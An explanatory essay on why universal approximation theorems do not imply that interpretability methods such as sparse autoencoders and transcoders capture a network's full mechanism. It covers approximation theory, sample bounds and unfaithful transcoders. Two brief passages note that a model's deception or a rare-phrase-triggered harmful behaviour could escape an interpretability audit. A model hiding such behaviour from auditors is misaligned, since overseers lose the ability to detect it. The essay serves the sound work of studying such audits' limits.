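# Why universal approximation does not show that an interpretation method captures everything inside a neural network

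## What would it mean for an interpretation method to capture everything in a network?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Many of its methods fit a second model, which people hope to understand, to some part of the network. Universal approximation theorems show that certain families of functions contain a close approximation of every continuous function. Some of the models that interpretability researchers fit belong to such families, but the theorems do not imply that a large enough model of this kind captures everything that goes on inside the network.

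### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using a stored table of numbers called weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear step before passing the result on. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is called an activation, and it changes with the input.

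Language models work on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of them are transformers, a design that alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the activation at each position on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard form of an MLP:

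MLP(x) = W₂·σ(W₁·x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the incoming activation, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. In the original transformer, σ was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each number σ produces is the output of one neuron.

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation exactly, but single neurons make poor units of explanation. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties that the network represents or uses, whether or not any single neuron corresponds to them. A feature often seems to be a direction in the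 space of activations, meaning a pattern spread over many neurons.

### What interpretation methods produce

The best-known tool for finding such patterns is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its formula is

x ≈ W_dec·f(W_enc·x + b) + c

and it is easiest to read from the inside out. The term W_enc·x + b turns an activation of, say, 512 numbers into several thousand numbers. The function f sets most of them to zero. Each of the several thousand slots is a latent, and the number left in it is that latent's activation level. W_dec holds one vector per latent, its dictionary vector. Multiply each dictionary vector by its latent's level, add them up, add the offset c, and the result should be close to the x that went in. Training pushes down the reconstruction error and, at the same time, a penalty on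 active latents, so that a reader has only a handful of latents to look at for any one activation.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of this kind on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and between 512 and 131,072 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The latent would not match a feature if it only reflected a pattern in the text that the network does not use, so the researchers also set it to zero and reran the rest of the network. The network's predictions of Arabic text got worse.

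A transcoder uses the same formula with a different target. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, introduced it to approximate what an MLP does rather than what an activation contains:

y ≈ W_dec·f(W_enc·x + b) + c

Now x is the MLP's input and y is its output, so the transcoder can replace the MLP. The transcoder's formula has the same form as the MLP's. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a transcoder is itself an MLP, only much wider and with a hidden layer that training has made sparse.

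A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from an activation. An alignment map is an invertible function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, so researchers can test whether the network behaves as the algorithm would.

Bricken and colleagues consider several ways to ask how much of an MLP an SAE captures. One could ask what fraction of the layer's contribution to the network's predictions the latents account for, how much of the network's behaviour a person can now understand, or, if a definite set of true features exists, what fraction of them the SAE has discovered. A method could do well on the first and badly on the other two. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard. It defines understanding a network's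 decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. The paper divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. Fitting an SAE is part of the first step.

### The tempting argument

A family of functions is a universal approximator if it contains, for every continuous function on a bounded closed region and every error above zero, a member within that error. With that definition the argument goes like this:

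1. The family of models that the method draws on is a universal approximator.
2. The maps inside the network, from one activation to the next, are continuous.
3. So some member of the family matches those maps as closely as anyone likes.
4. So the method captures everything in the network.

Step 2 mostly holds, because multiplication, addition and ReLU are all continuous, and so is any chain of them. Networks that send each token to a few sub-networks out of many are one exception, since a tiny change in the input can switch which sub-networks are chosen and make the output jump. Such exceptions are not an important flaw in the argument.

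Step 1 holds for a transcoder if there is no limit on how many latents it has or how many can be active at once. But the limit on active latents is what makes a transcoder useful for interpretation, and the classical theorems are about networks without that limit.

The match in step 3 is so easy for an SAE that it requires no theorem, because the SAE only has to reproduce the activation it received. If an activation has 512 numbers, the SAE can use two latents for each, one that copies the number when it is positive and one that copies its size when it is negative. These 1,024 latents rebuild every activation perfectly, but the user learns nothing from them because they are just the original numbers under new labels. The sparsity penalty exists to discourage solutions like this one. Extra power can even be a drawback. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over stronger dictionary-learning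 algorithms partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot use.

Even if step 3 is true, step 4 does not follow, because "captures everything" conflates four claims: that a matching member exists, that someone can find it, that it is the only one, and that a person can understand it.

Steps 1 to 3 support only the claim about existence. They describe the method's representational capacity, which is the set of functions or explanations it can express.

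Even if the family contains a suitable SAE, training may not find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this distinction: "A universal approximation theorem is not a training theorem." Researchers start with random parameters and adjust them gradually using a finite sample of activations, and this process can settle on an SAE much worse than the best one in the family.

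Another question is whether the interpretation is unique. Researchers call a problem identifiable if the data and the stated criteria determine a single answer, up to harmless changes such as listing the latents in a different order. If two transcoders match an MLP equally well but break its work into different pieces, a good match cannot justify believing either breakdown. A theorem guaranteeing that at least one close match exists does not rule out thousands of others.

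The matching member may also be as hard to interpret as the original network. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information, and they allow that some of the concepts a network relies on have no natural human description. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists interpretability among the things that a small training error does not imply. The networks in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) are built by hand, so every weight has a known function. A trained network that computes the same thing may have its neurons reordered, rescaled and entangled, so the known functions do not carry over to it. The paper treats the number of possible orderings as a fundamental limit on interpretation, which seems too strong. Entanglement is a more serious obstacle than reordering, since a description that ignores the order of the neurons still applies after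 any reordering.

Two sorting programs can produce identical outputs for every list and still work differently. Suppose one takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already in order, while the other cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the two. Halfway through a list of ten, the first program has five numbers in order and five untouched. Just before its final merge, the second has two ordered groups of five. When a long list doubles in length, the first program typically takes about four times as long, and the second takes only a little more than twice as long. Someone who used the first program to explain the second would predict every output correctly but be wrong about how the second program produces it. Knowing that some program reproduces the outputs also doesn't help if nobody has written that program down or if it is a million lines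 of unreadable code.

### Who argues anything like this?

No published author appears to make the argument in its simplest form. The closest argument is about intelligence rather than interpretation, and infers that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) replies that representational capacity "is not the bottleneck", but that the theorem does not establish whether training on finite data will ever find the right weights. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) connects a universality theorem with interpretability, and describes its main result as providing "a basic form" of interpretability. But the result starts from a known circuit and constructs a network that mirrors the circuit's steps. Interpretation has to do the reverse, starting from a network that nobody designed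 and working out its unknown steps.

Researchers say that larger dictionaries will reveal more, and perhaps eventually everything. Bricken and colleagues suspect that an "idealized set of features" exists, and that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find it. They base this on seeing latents split as the dictionary grew, not on universal approximation. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. With 4,096 there were three, including one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text, and with 16,384 there were many more. It is reasonable to guess from this pattern that the coarse latents summarize finer ones, but they acknowledge that this is only a guess. They add that on some views of how networks store features, finding the correct number of features "may not be well-posed", and they call how fully their latents describe the layer the question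 "we're least able to answer".

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write that "autoencoders need to be very large to recover all relevant features". Read strictly, this means that size is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which presents the same work, reports a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents and suggests that a full map of a leading model's concepts may take billions or trillions. It also warns that many latents remain hard to interpret, that there is no good way to check interpretations, and that finding features at one point in a model is only one step towards explaining it. Anthropic was more hopeful in 2023, when it announced the results of Bricken and colleagues and wrote that the next main obstacle felt like "engineering rather than science". *Unboxing the Black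 Box* (2025), a review, says in a section on the challenges facing mechanistic interpretability that the field promises "to fully uncover the computations of neural networks".

The most useful account of the belief behind such remarks is a critical essay, Lewis Smith's *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). It separates a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some things as directions in activation space, from a strong one, that any mechanism in the network breaks down usefully into such directions. Smith argues that finding many examples supports the weak hypothesis but gives little support to the strong one. In the discussion under the essay, Smith adds that strong versions seem to predict a set of true features that a wide enough SAE should converge on, and that to Smith's knowledge nobody had found evidence of this even in toy models. Smith later wrote that the strong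 view had been "extremely widespread and influential" among interpretability researchers, though they "very rarely explicitly outlined or articulated" it, and judged that far fewer hold it now.

The bare argument is therefore partly a reconstruction, and it would be unfair to attribute it to anyone in particular. The weaker versions are still worth examining because they share its weakness. The claim that "a big enough SAE will find all the features" assumes that there is a definite set of features, that sparsity identifies it, and that training finds it. Each assumption might be true, but each needs its own evidence, which expressive power does not provide. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present what an SAE finds as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features".

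The difference matters in practice when someone wants to show that a network lacks a dangerous capability. Barez and colleagues say this is one of the tasks that most needs mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. If an auditor finds no trace of deception among an SAE's latents, the result is reassuring only if deception would have appeared in that SAE, and it doesn't help that another SAE exists in which it would appear.

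## What do universal approximation theorems prove?

Step 1 of the tempting argument, that a method's family of models is a universal approximator, rests on a theorem whose guarantee depends on the order of its clauses. For networks with one hidden layer it reads:

For every continuous function f, every compact set K and every ε > 0, there are a width N and weights α_j, w_j and θ_j such that

|α₁·σ(w₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_N·σ(w_N·x + θ_N) − f(x)| < ε for every x in K.

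A compact set is a region that is bounded and includes its own edges, such as a cube together with its faces. Each term in the sum is one hidden neuron. We choose the width N after fixing the function, the region and the error, so N may depend on all three. The same N doesn't have to work for every function. With ReLU, no single N could, because on a line a ReLU network with N hidden neurons bends in at most N places, and some functions bend more often.

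Mathematicians express the same fact by calling the networks dense in the continuous functions. The lecture notes *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) give the standard example of density, that fractions are dense in the real numbers. The fraction 22/7 is within 0.002 of π, 355/113 is within 0.0000003, and there is always a closer one. But we can know that some fraction lies within a billionth of π without knowing which one, and π itself is still not a fraction.

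### From sigmoids to ReLU

*Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) proves the theorem for the unit cube and any continuous sigmoidal σ, meaning one that approaches 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some continuous function stays a fixed distance away from every network. The Hahn–Banach theorem then gives a nonzero weighting of the points of the cube, with positive and negative weights, under which the weighted total of every network's output is zero. This includes networks with a single neuron. Scaling up a neuron's weights turns its output into a sharp step, so the weighting must give zero to any part of the cube that a flat cut slices off. Steps can build up sine and cosine waves, so the weighting also gives zero to every wave, and a weighting that does this must be zero everywhere. That contradicts the weighting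 being nonzero, so no such function exists.

This argument does not construct a network, and it places no limit on the number of neurons or the size of the weights. Cybenko wrote that "we have focused only on existence" and suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* that universal approximation holds on any compact set and for any σ that rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, even if it jumps. They also showed that for practically any function, continuous or not, and any probability distribution over its inputs, some network differs noticeably from the function only with a small probability. They concluded that a network's failure in an application must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the input does not determine.

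The same paper also proves a less famous result that is more directly relevant to interpretation. A network with n hidden units can exactly match any n target values at n distinct points. A substitute model with enough units could therefore match every activation in a researcher's sample and still differ from the layer everywhere in between.

*Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) showed that most of the earlier results were special cases of a single general one. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) states this result for continuous σ: the networks are universal if and only if σ is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding neurons does not raise the degree of the output. For example, a sum of quadratics is still a quadratic, however many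 neurons contribute to it. ReLU grows without limit, so it is not sigmoidal, but it is universal because it is not a polynomial. Its universality also follows from earlier work, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, which makes it one of the functions that Hornik and colleagues had already covered.

Universality is common. Polynomials of unlimited degree have it, and Sutherland remarks that people could just as truly say "decision trees can do anything!!" A tree with a separate leaf for every tiny region of the input space can approximate any continuous function. If universality showed that a method captures everything in a network, it would show the same for this tree, which is only a very large table of inputs and outputs.

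### What an approximation costs

Take a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 10, and ask for an error of no more than 0.01. Cut the interval into equal pieces and join the function's values at the cut points with straight lines. Within a piece of width h, the function can stray from its line by at most 10h/2, which happens if it climbs at full slope for half the piece and then comes straight back down. A width of 0.002 is therefore small enough, and that makes 500 pieces. A ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons reproduces the joined-up line exactly:

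G(x) = f(0) + c₀·ReLU(x) + c₁·ReLU(x − 0.002) + … + c₄₉₉·ReLU(x − 0.998)

Here c₀ is the slope of the first piece, and each later c is the change in slope at its cut point. For example, ReLU(x − 0.998) stays at zero until x passes 0.998, so its neuron affects only the last piece. Anyone who knows f can write down these weights without training a network. Sutherland's version of the construction uses flat steps instead of sloping lines and needs 1,000 units for the same numbers.

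For many functions most of this cost comes from the construction. A straight line of slope 10 needs one neuron, not 500. A single sine wave with the same maximum slope needs about 30 pieces, because on a smooth curve the error shrinks with the square of the width. But a zigzag that climbs and falls at slope 10, turning every 0.002, really does need about 500 neurons if the network has one hidden layer. Its peaks stand 0.02 above its troughs, so anything that stays less than 0.01 away has to turn as often as it does, and every turn takes a neuron. (Deeper networks can make a regular zigzag more cheaply, by folding the interval over on itself.)

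In ten dimensions, a grid with the same spacing has 500¹⁰ cells, or about 10²⁷. Sutherland describes a construction that needs ReLU units in proportion to the number of cells, as well as very large weights, and still controls only the average error. Sutherland adds that the exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable for arbitrary continuous functions.

A counting argument shows why. A function can have a spike of height 0.01 in every cell, each pointing up or down. With sides of slope 10, each spike just fits. Two functions with different choices of directions are 0.02 apart at the tip of some spike, so no network is less than 0.01 away from both. Each of the 2 to the power of 10²⁷ choices therefore needs its own network, and specifying one of these networks takes 10²⁷ bits. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ weights, tens of trillions of times as many as a trillion-weight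 model has. Using a deeper network or a decision tree does not reduce the number of bits needed.

This bound does not apply to functions that a short calculation can produce. Sutherland notes that if a computer can evaluate a true-or-false function in T steps, a network whose size grows no faster than T² can represent it. The MLPs inside a language model are even easier cases, because each MLP is already a network that computes its own function exactly. Cybenko's astronomical numbers are therefore mostly irrelevant to interpretation. But nobody understands the original MLP, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that a readable network of similar size could match it.

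### From existence to learning

The theorem does not give a usable value of N or a procedure for finding the weights. It also does not determine a unique network. For example, splitting a neuron into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, gives a different network that computes the same function, and there are less trivial alternatives.

The guarantee also holds only on K. The 500-neuron network above tracks f between 0 and 1, but past 1 it continues in a straight line, whatever f does. Kratsios (2020), in *The Universal Approximation Property*, points out that the known guarantees for ordinary networks hold only on compact sets. The paper constructs a modified architecture that can approximate any continuous function with reasonable growth over the whole input space. For an interpretation method, K is at best the region that the collected activations fill, and an attacker's unusual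 prompt may push the network's activations outside it.

The size of a universal family also makes learning harder. Sutherland shows that thresholding the outputs of functions in such a family can produce every possible labelling of any finite set of points. No fixed number of examples is therefore enough to learn a good classifier from the family for every target and input distribution. Optimization is another obstacle. Finding the best weights for even a single ReLU unit is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all cases.

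In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) set optimization aside and studied how many values of a function an algorithm must see before it can guarantee an error below ε everywhere. They considered functions that networks approximate well, meaning that the error of the best network with n weights falls at least as fast as n^(−α). A large α means that the function is very easy to express. However large α is, the algorithm needs at least on the order of ε^(−d) values in d dimensions. For ten dimensions and an error of 0.01, this lower bound is about 10²⁰ values, up to a constant factor, and halving the error multiplies the bound by 1,024.

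The proof again relies on spikes. A modest ReLU network can produce a narrow "hat" that is zero almost everywhere, so hats belong to the class of easily expressed functions. If no sample lands on the hat, every observed value is zero, and no algorithm can determine whether the hat is there. The bound holds regardless of computing time, so faster hardware and better optimizers cannot overcome it. Grohs and Voigtlaender add that common regularization methods, which keep weights small, do not help either. By contrast, for functions that polynomials approximate well, algorithms can achieve the theoretical rate from samples.

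Average error is much easier to control, because a narrow hat barely changes an average. For functions that networks approximate very well, roughly ε^(−2) samples are enough in any dimension, although the algorithm that achieves this may be too slow to run. The usual scores for interpretation methods, such as explained variance (the share of the variation in activations that a reconstruction reproduces), are also averages. A substitute model could therefore score well and completely miss a harmful behaviour that a rare phrase triggers, because that behaviour, like a narrow hat, affects few inputs.

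The bound describes the worst function in a large class, so it doesn't predict how many samples a real network needs. For activations of 512 numbers, it would require on the order of 2⁵¹² samples even for an error of one half. Bricken and colleagues found useful latents with 8 billion, so the layers that training produces are evidently much easier to learn from samples than the worst case. The bound also assumes an algorithm that sees only sampled values, but interpretability researchers have the network's weights and could in principle learn from them what no sample shows. Standard SAE training doesn't take advantage of this, because it uses only sampled activations.

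### Accurate networks that no algorithm can compute

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, found cases where the obstacle is computation itself. They studied the problem of recovering an unknown list of numbers x from measurements y ≈ A·x when there are fewer measurements than unknowns, as in fast medical scans. A common approach is to choose the x that minimizes

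λ‖x‖₁ + ‖A·x − y‖₂

where ‖x‖₁ adds up the sizes of the entries and so favours an x with few non-zero ones, ‖A·x − y‖₂ measures the misfit, and λ balances the two. An SAE's encoder has a very similar job. Read A as the dictionary, y as an activation and x as the levels of the latents, and the task is to explain the activation with few latents.

Colbrook and colleagues proved that there are families of these problems, well behaved by the usual numerical measures, for which accurate networks exist but no algorithm can produce one that is correct to six digits with a probability above one half. Some algorithm can reach five digits, but only with arbitrarily many training data. Four digits are possible with a small, fixed number of samples. The same pattern holds if six is replaced by any whole number from three up.

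A problem with two unknowns shows how an answer can exist even though no algorithm can reliably compute it. Minimize |x₁| + |x₂| subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, where a₁ and a₂ are both close to 1. The best solution sets the unknown with the smaller coefficient to zero, and if the coefficients are equal, any split between the unknowns is equally good. An algorithm can read only finitely many digits of a₁ and a₂ before it returns an answer. If those digits are the same for both coefficients, any split it returns is far from at least one of the two solutions in which one unknown is zero, and the unread digits may make that solution the correct one.

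Training runs showed the same behaviour. *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook's slides about the result, reports a test with 19 measurements, 20 unknowns and 8,000 training samples. On problems where an error of 0.1 was unattainable in theory, two kinds of network had errors of 0.30 and 0.26, and giving them more precise inputs made no real difference. On a second family of problems, where the unattainable error was 0.001, the errors were 0.0030 and 0.0026.

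These families are deliberately difficult, and nobody has shown that SAE dictionaries are among them. Colbrook and colleagues also give conditions under which an algorithm succeeds, producing stable networks whose error falls exponentially as layers are added, down to a level set by the noise. Roughly, the conditions require that A never send a sizeable x with few non-zero entries to nearly zero. A dictionary with two almost identical vectors violates this requirement, because subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing.

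In a related result, Bastounis and colleagues proved that for some simple classification problems, every network of a given fixed size is either inaccurate or unstable, meaning that a tiny change to the input can flip its answer. A stable and accurate network exists, but its size has to depend on the data, so choosing an architecture in advance can rule it out.

### An exact formula that explains nothing

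The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which dates from the 1950s, promises more than approximation. Any continuous function of n variables on a cube is exactly equal to a sum of 2n + 1 terms:

f(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_q Φ_q(φ_{q,1}(x₁) + … + φ_{q,n}(x_n))

Every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable, and the only other operation is addition. For two variables, there are five outer functions Φ and ten inner functions φ. Only the outer functions need to change from one f to another. This looks ideal for interpretation, since anyone can plot a function of one variable.

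One proof for two variables shows what the plots would contain. It covers the square with a grid of small blocks separated by narrow gaps. It chooses inner functions that are constant across each block and whose sum is different for every block, so the sum serves as the block's address. The outer function maps each address to the value of f on that block. Points in the gaps have no proper address, so the proof uses five overlapping grids, arranged so that every point lies inside a block in at least three. Repeatedly applying the same procedure to the remaining error makes the formula exact. The result is essentially a lookup table. The outer functions contain all the complexity of f, and their inputs are addresses that mean nothing in themselves.

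Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, declared Kolmogorov's theorem irrelevant to neural networks. In *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, Kurkova (1991) restates one of their objections, that the inner functions are "highly nonsmooth". Their graphs can even be fractal. Some roughness is unavoidable, because the theorem is false if all the functions must have continuous derivatives. Schmidt-Hieber (2021) adds that the original proof was non-constructive and gave very little insight into how the representation works.

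Kurkova replied that the roughness matters less if an approximation is good enough. Each one-variable function can be replaced with an arbitrarily close sum of sigmoids, and the theorem then yields an ordinary network with an upper limit on the number of hidden units. This makes the theorem applicable to what networks can express, but it does not make the individual functions meaningful. Hornik and colleagues had already written that Kolmogorov's result "does not and cannot explain the successes achieved in applications".

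In 2024, Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a one-variable curve for every connection and add up the results at each node. Press coverage that year presented them as a route to more understandable AI. When a small KAN has learned a simple formula, a person may well be able to recognize it from the curves. But this readability does not come from the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, because KANs use smooth curves and often more than two layers, while the theorem's exact representation relies on rough functions in exactly two layers. Large KANs are also hard to read, since a layer that turns 512 numbers into 2,048 has more than a million curves.

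In a 2026 article on common misinterpretations of the two theorems, the mathematician Vugar Ismailov notes that the Kolmogorov–Arnold formula extends to every function of several variables, including discontinuous ones, with the same inner functions as in the continuous case. This weakens the interpretability argument further, because we learn nothing about a particular network from the fact that it has a decomposition every such function has.

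### Why a limit on active latents changes the picture

The classical theorems let every hidden neuron contribute to every output. Some SAEs and transcoders instead allow only a fixed number of latents, k, to be active at once, out of a dictionary of M vectors. For each choice of k latents, the possible reconstructions form a flat piece of space with at most k dimensions, such as a line if k is 1 or a plane if k is 2. There are finitely many such choices, so all of the model's possible outputs lie on finitely many flat pieces.

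Suppose that activations are points in a plane, that k is 1, and that the dictionary has eight evenly spaced vectors. With no offset, the reconstructions lie on eight rays from the origin. A point at distance 1 from the origin and halfway between two rays is 0.38 away from the nearest reconstruction, and training cannot reduce that distance. Getting every point at distance 1 within 0.01 of a reconstruction takes 315 dictionary vectors. For any fixed M and k, some inputs have a minimum error above zero, so a sparse model with a fixed dictionary is not a universal approximator.

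Universality holds again if k is large enough. For example, the SAE described earlier that copies 512 numbers with 1,024 latents needs up to 512 of them active at once. Universality also holds if k stays fixed while M grows without limit, because the dictionary can eventually include a vector close to every direction. But in high dimensions, the dictionary would have to be exponentially large, effectively making it another lookup table.

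(Sparse connections between neurons are a different matter. Kratsios showed that deep networks can remain universal when many of their early connections are missing, provided that σ is of a suitable kind.)

The limit is severe at realistic sizes. With activations of 512 numbers, 4,096 latents and 32 active at a time, there are about 10⁸⁰ flat pieces. Each piece comes within 0.6 of fewer than one in 10⁸⁵ of the points at distance 1 from the origin, so all the pieces together miss more than 99.99% of those points by more than 0.6. If activations pointed in random directions, a dictionary of this size would almost always fail to reproduce even 64% of their squared length, however well it was trained.

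Real activations do not point in random directions, and SAEs often reconstruct them much better than they could reconstruct random ones, though trained SAEs can still fall short of what their dictionaries allow. This better reconstruction is evidence that the activations have a structure that suits sparse sums, because the SAE could have failed to achieve it. An unrestricted universal approximator can fit activations with or without structure, so a good fit from one is not evidence of structure.

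## If a substitute gives the same outputs, does it work the same way?

The SAE described earlier, which rebuilds 512 numbers perfectly with 1,024 latents, relies on an identity that holds for any number x_i:

x_i = ReLU(x_i) − ReLU(−x_i)

In the same way, 2n latents rebuild every activation of n numbers exactly.

Anyone could write down this SAE before the network exists. It would rebuild the activations of an untrained network just as well, or a list of random numbers, so its success says nothing about what the network learned. It is also far from unique. For any rotation Q,

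x = Qᵀ·(ReLU(Q·x) − ReLU(−Q·x))

where Q turns the activation onto new axes and Qᵀ turns it back. There are infinitely many rotations, and each gives a perfect SAE with different latents.

Sparsity can help to choose between SAEs that reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose each activation has two numbers and always lies on one of two diagonals, like (3, 3) or (2, −2). The unrotated SAE needs two active latents for each activation. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the diagonals become the axes and one active latent is enough. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the rotated one is sparser only because these activations lie on the diagonals. If they were spread evenly over the plane, no rotation would make one latent enough. How good the explanation is therefore depends on the sparsity assumption, not on the SAE's capacity.

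### Contents and computation

A substitute is mechanistically faithful if it computes its result by the same steps as the part it replaces. In an informal Anthropic note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that errors are more serious in a transcoder, which models a computation, than in an SAE, which models only what an activation contains. An SAE's latents are a choice of axes for describing activations. In Olah's view, the description is valid if the latents are understandable and rebuild the activation, even if it is awkward for studying the computation. But a transcoder can have understandable latents and accurate outputs on all the text anyone has tried, and still reach those outputs by steps that the layer does not take.

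When researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders in 2024, Olah writes, the size of this change was underappreciated, including by Olah. The training objective in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, ‖z‖₁ adds up the latents' activation levels, and λ sets how much sparsity counts. The paper calls the first term the "faithfulness loss", but it measures only whether the outputs agree. Neither term refers to the MLP's weights or to its hidden neurons.

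Yet the main benefit the paper claims for transcoders depends on more than matching outputs. To find how strongly one latent directly drives a latent in a later layer, a researcher multiplies the first latent's activation by a fixed number computed from its dictionary vector and the second latent's input weights. Because this number is the same for every input, it seems to describe the connection on all text, including text nobody has tried. For example, the input weights of one latent in a transcoder for GPT-2 small pick out word endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent responds to Polish and similar surnames. But these weights belong to the transcoder, so conclusions drawn from them apply to the network on new text only to the extent that the transcoder is mechanistically faithful.

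### The absolute-value experiment

Olah built a toy case in which the true mechanism is known. The network has one layer, which replaces every number in its input with its absolute value. A ReLU layer does this exactly with two neurons per number:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

One neuron handles positive values, the other handles negative values, and each input number affects only its own output. A transcoder with two latents per number can express the same mechanism exactly.

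In the training data, each x_i is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. The sparsity penalty is a variant that levels off as a latent's activation rises, so it comes closer to counting active latents. The transcoder learns the true mechanism almost perfectly on these data.

Olah then repeats one special input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times in the data. When p makes up 5% of the inputs, the transcoder acquires a new latent that contributes

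p·ReLU(w·(p·x) − b)

to the output. Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers, and w and b are learned. The latent is active when that sum is close to 3, and it outputs p. Since p is its own absolute value, the output is correct. But the latent has memorised a data point that means nothing special to the network, which has no unit for recognising p. The latents that handle the first three numbers also shift, so that they no longer respond to p.

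Repetition and sparsity pressure together produce this memorisation. The true mechanism needs three active latents for p, while the memorising latent needs only itself. At 5% repetition, memorising p reduces the average number of active latents per input by 0.1. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that memorisation depended on the product of the two. The transcoder had enough capacity for the true mechanism, and training normally found it, but here the objective favoured memorisation. Real training text also contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, although a language model may well memorise some of those itself, in which case a latent for them would be faithful.

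The two mechanisms give different outputs on inputs near p. Suppose that w = 2, b = 5 and no other latent responds. On p itself, the memorising latent's level is 2·3 − 5 = 1, which is right. If the first number is lowered to 0.9, the network outputs 0.9, 1 and 1 in the first three places. The latent's level falls to 2·2.9 − 5 = 0.8, so the transcoder outputs 0.8 in all three. Someone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network's second output depends on its first input, and no test on p would reveal the mistake.

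Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. One clear example in a toy network is enough to show that unfaithful transcoders can occur, but it can't show how often they occur in language models.

### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

The Jacobian of a layer is a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the network's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising latent above has a 2 in all nine places. Olah therefore tried Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty to the training objective:

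‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two tables. Computing it in full would take a lot of computation for a large layer, so the method compares how the two outputs change when the input moves in a random direction. On average this gives the same penalty, up to a constant factor. In the toy problem the memorising latent disappeared, although the latents for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

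Derivatives are informative about mechanisms partly because irrelevant differences in weights don't affect them. Reordering a layer's neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights while halving its output weights, changes the layer's weights but not its Jacobian. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum with one term for each active neuron, so Jacobians across many inputs also reflect which neurons are active together.

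Olah points out two difficulties with matching the Jacobian. First, a transcoder can achieve a misleading match by giving some latents large weights and very negative offsets. These latents have steep derivatives but are barely active, so the usual sparsity penalty on them is small. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several shared neurons. When one feature is active, the Jacobian then also contains weak traces of those neurons' other functions, and an explanation should leave these traces out.

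A more basic limit is that the Jacobian depends only on the function a layer computes, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that compute the same function. For instance, the absolute value of x also equals 2·ReLU(x) − x, which has the same outputs and derivatives as the network's mechanism but takes different steps. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) introduced skip transcoders, which add a linear term to the usual formula and reconstruct MLP outputs more accurately. A skip transcoder could use its linear term for −x and one latent for 2·ReLU(x). That latent is active only when x is positive, so sparsity pressure would favour this version over the network's own mechanism.

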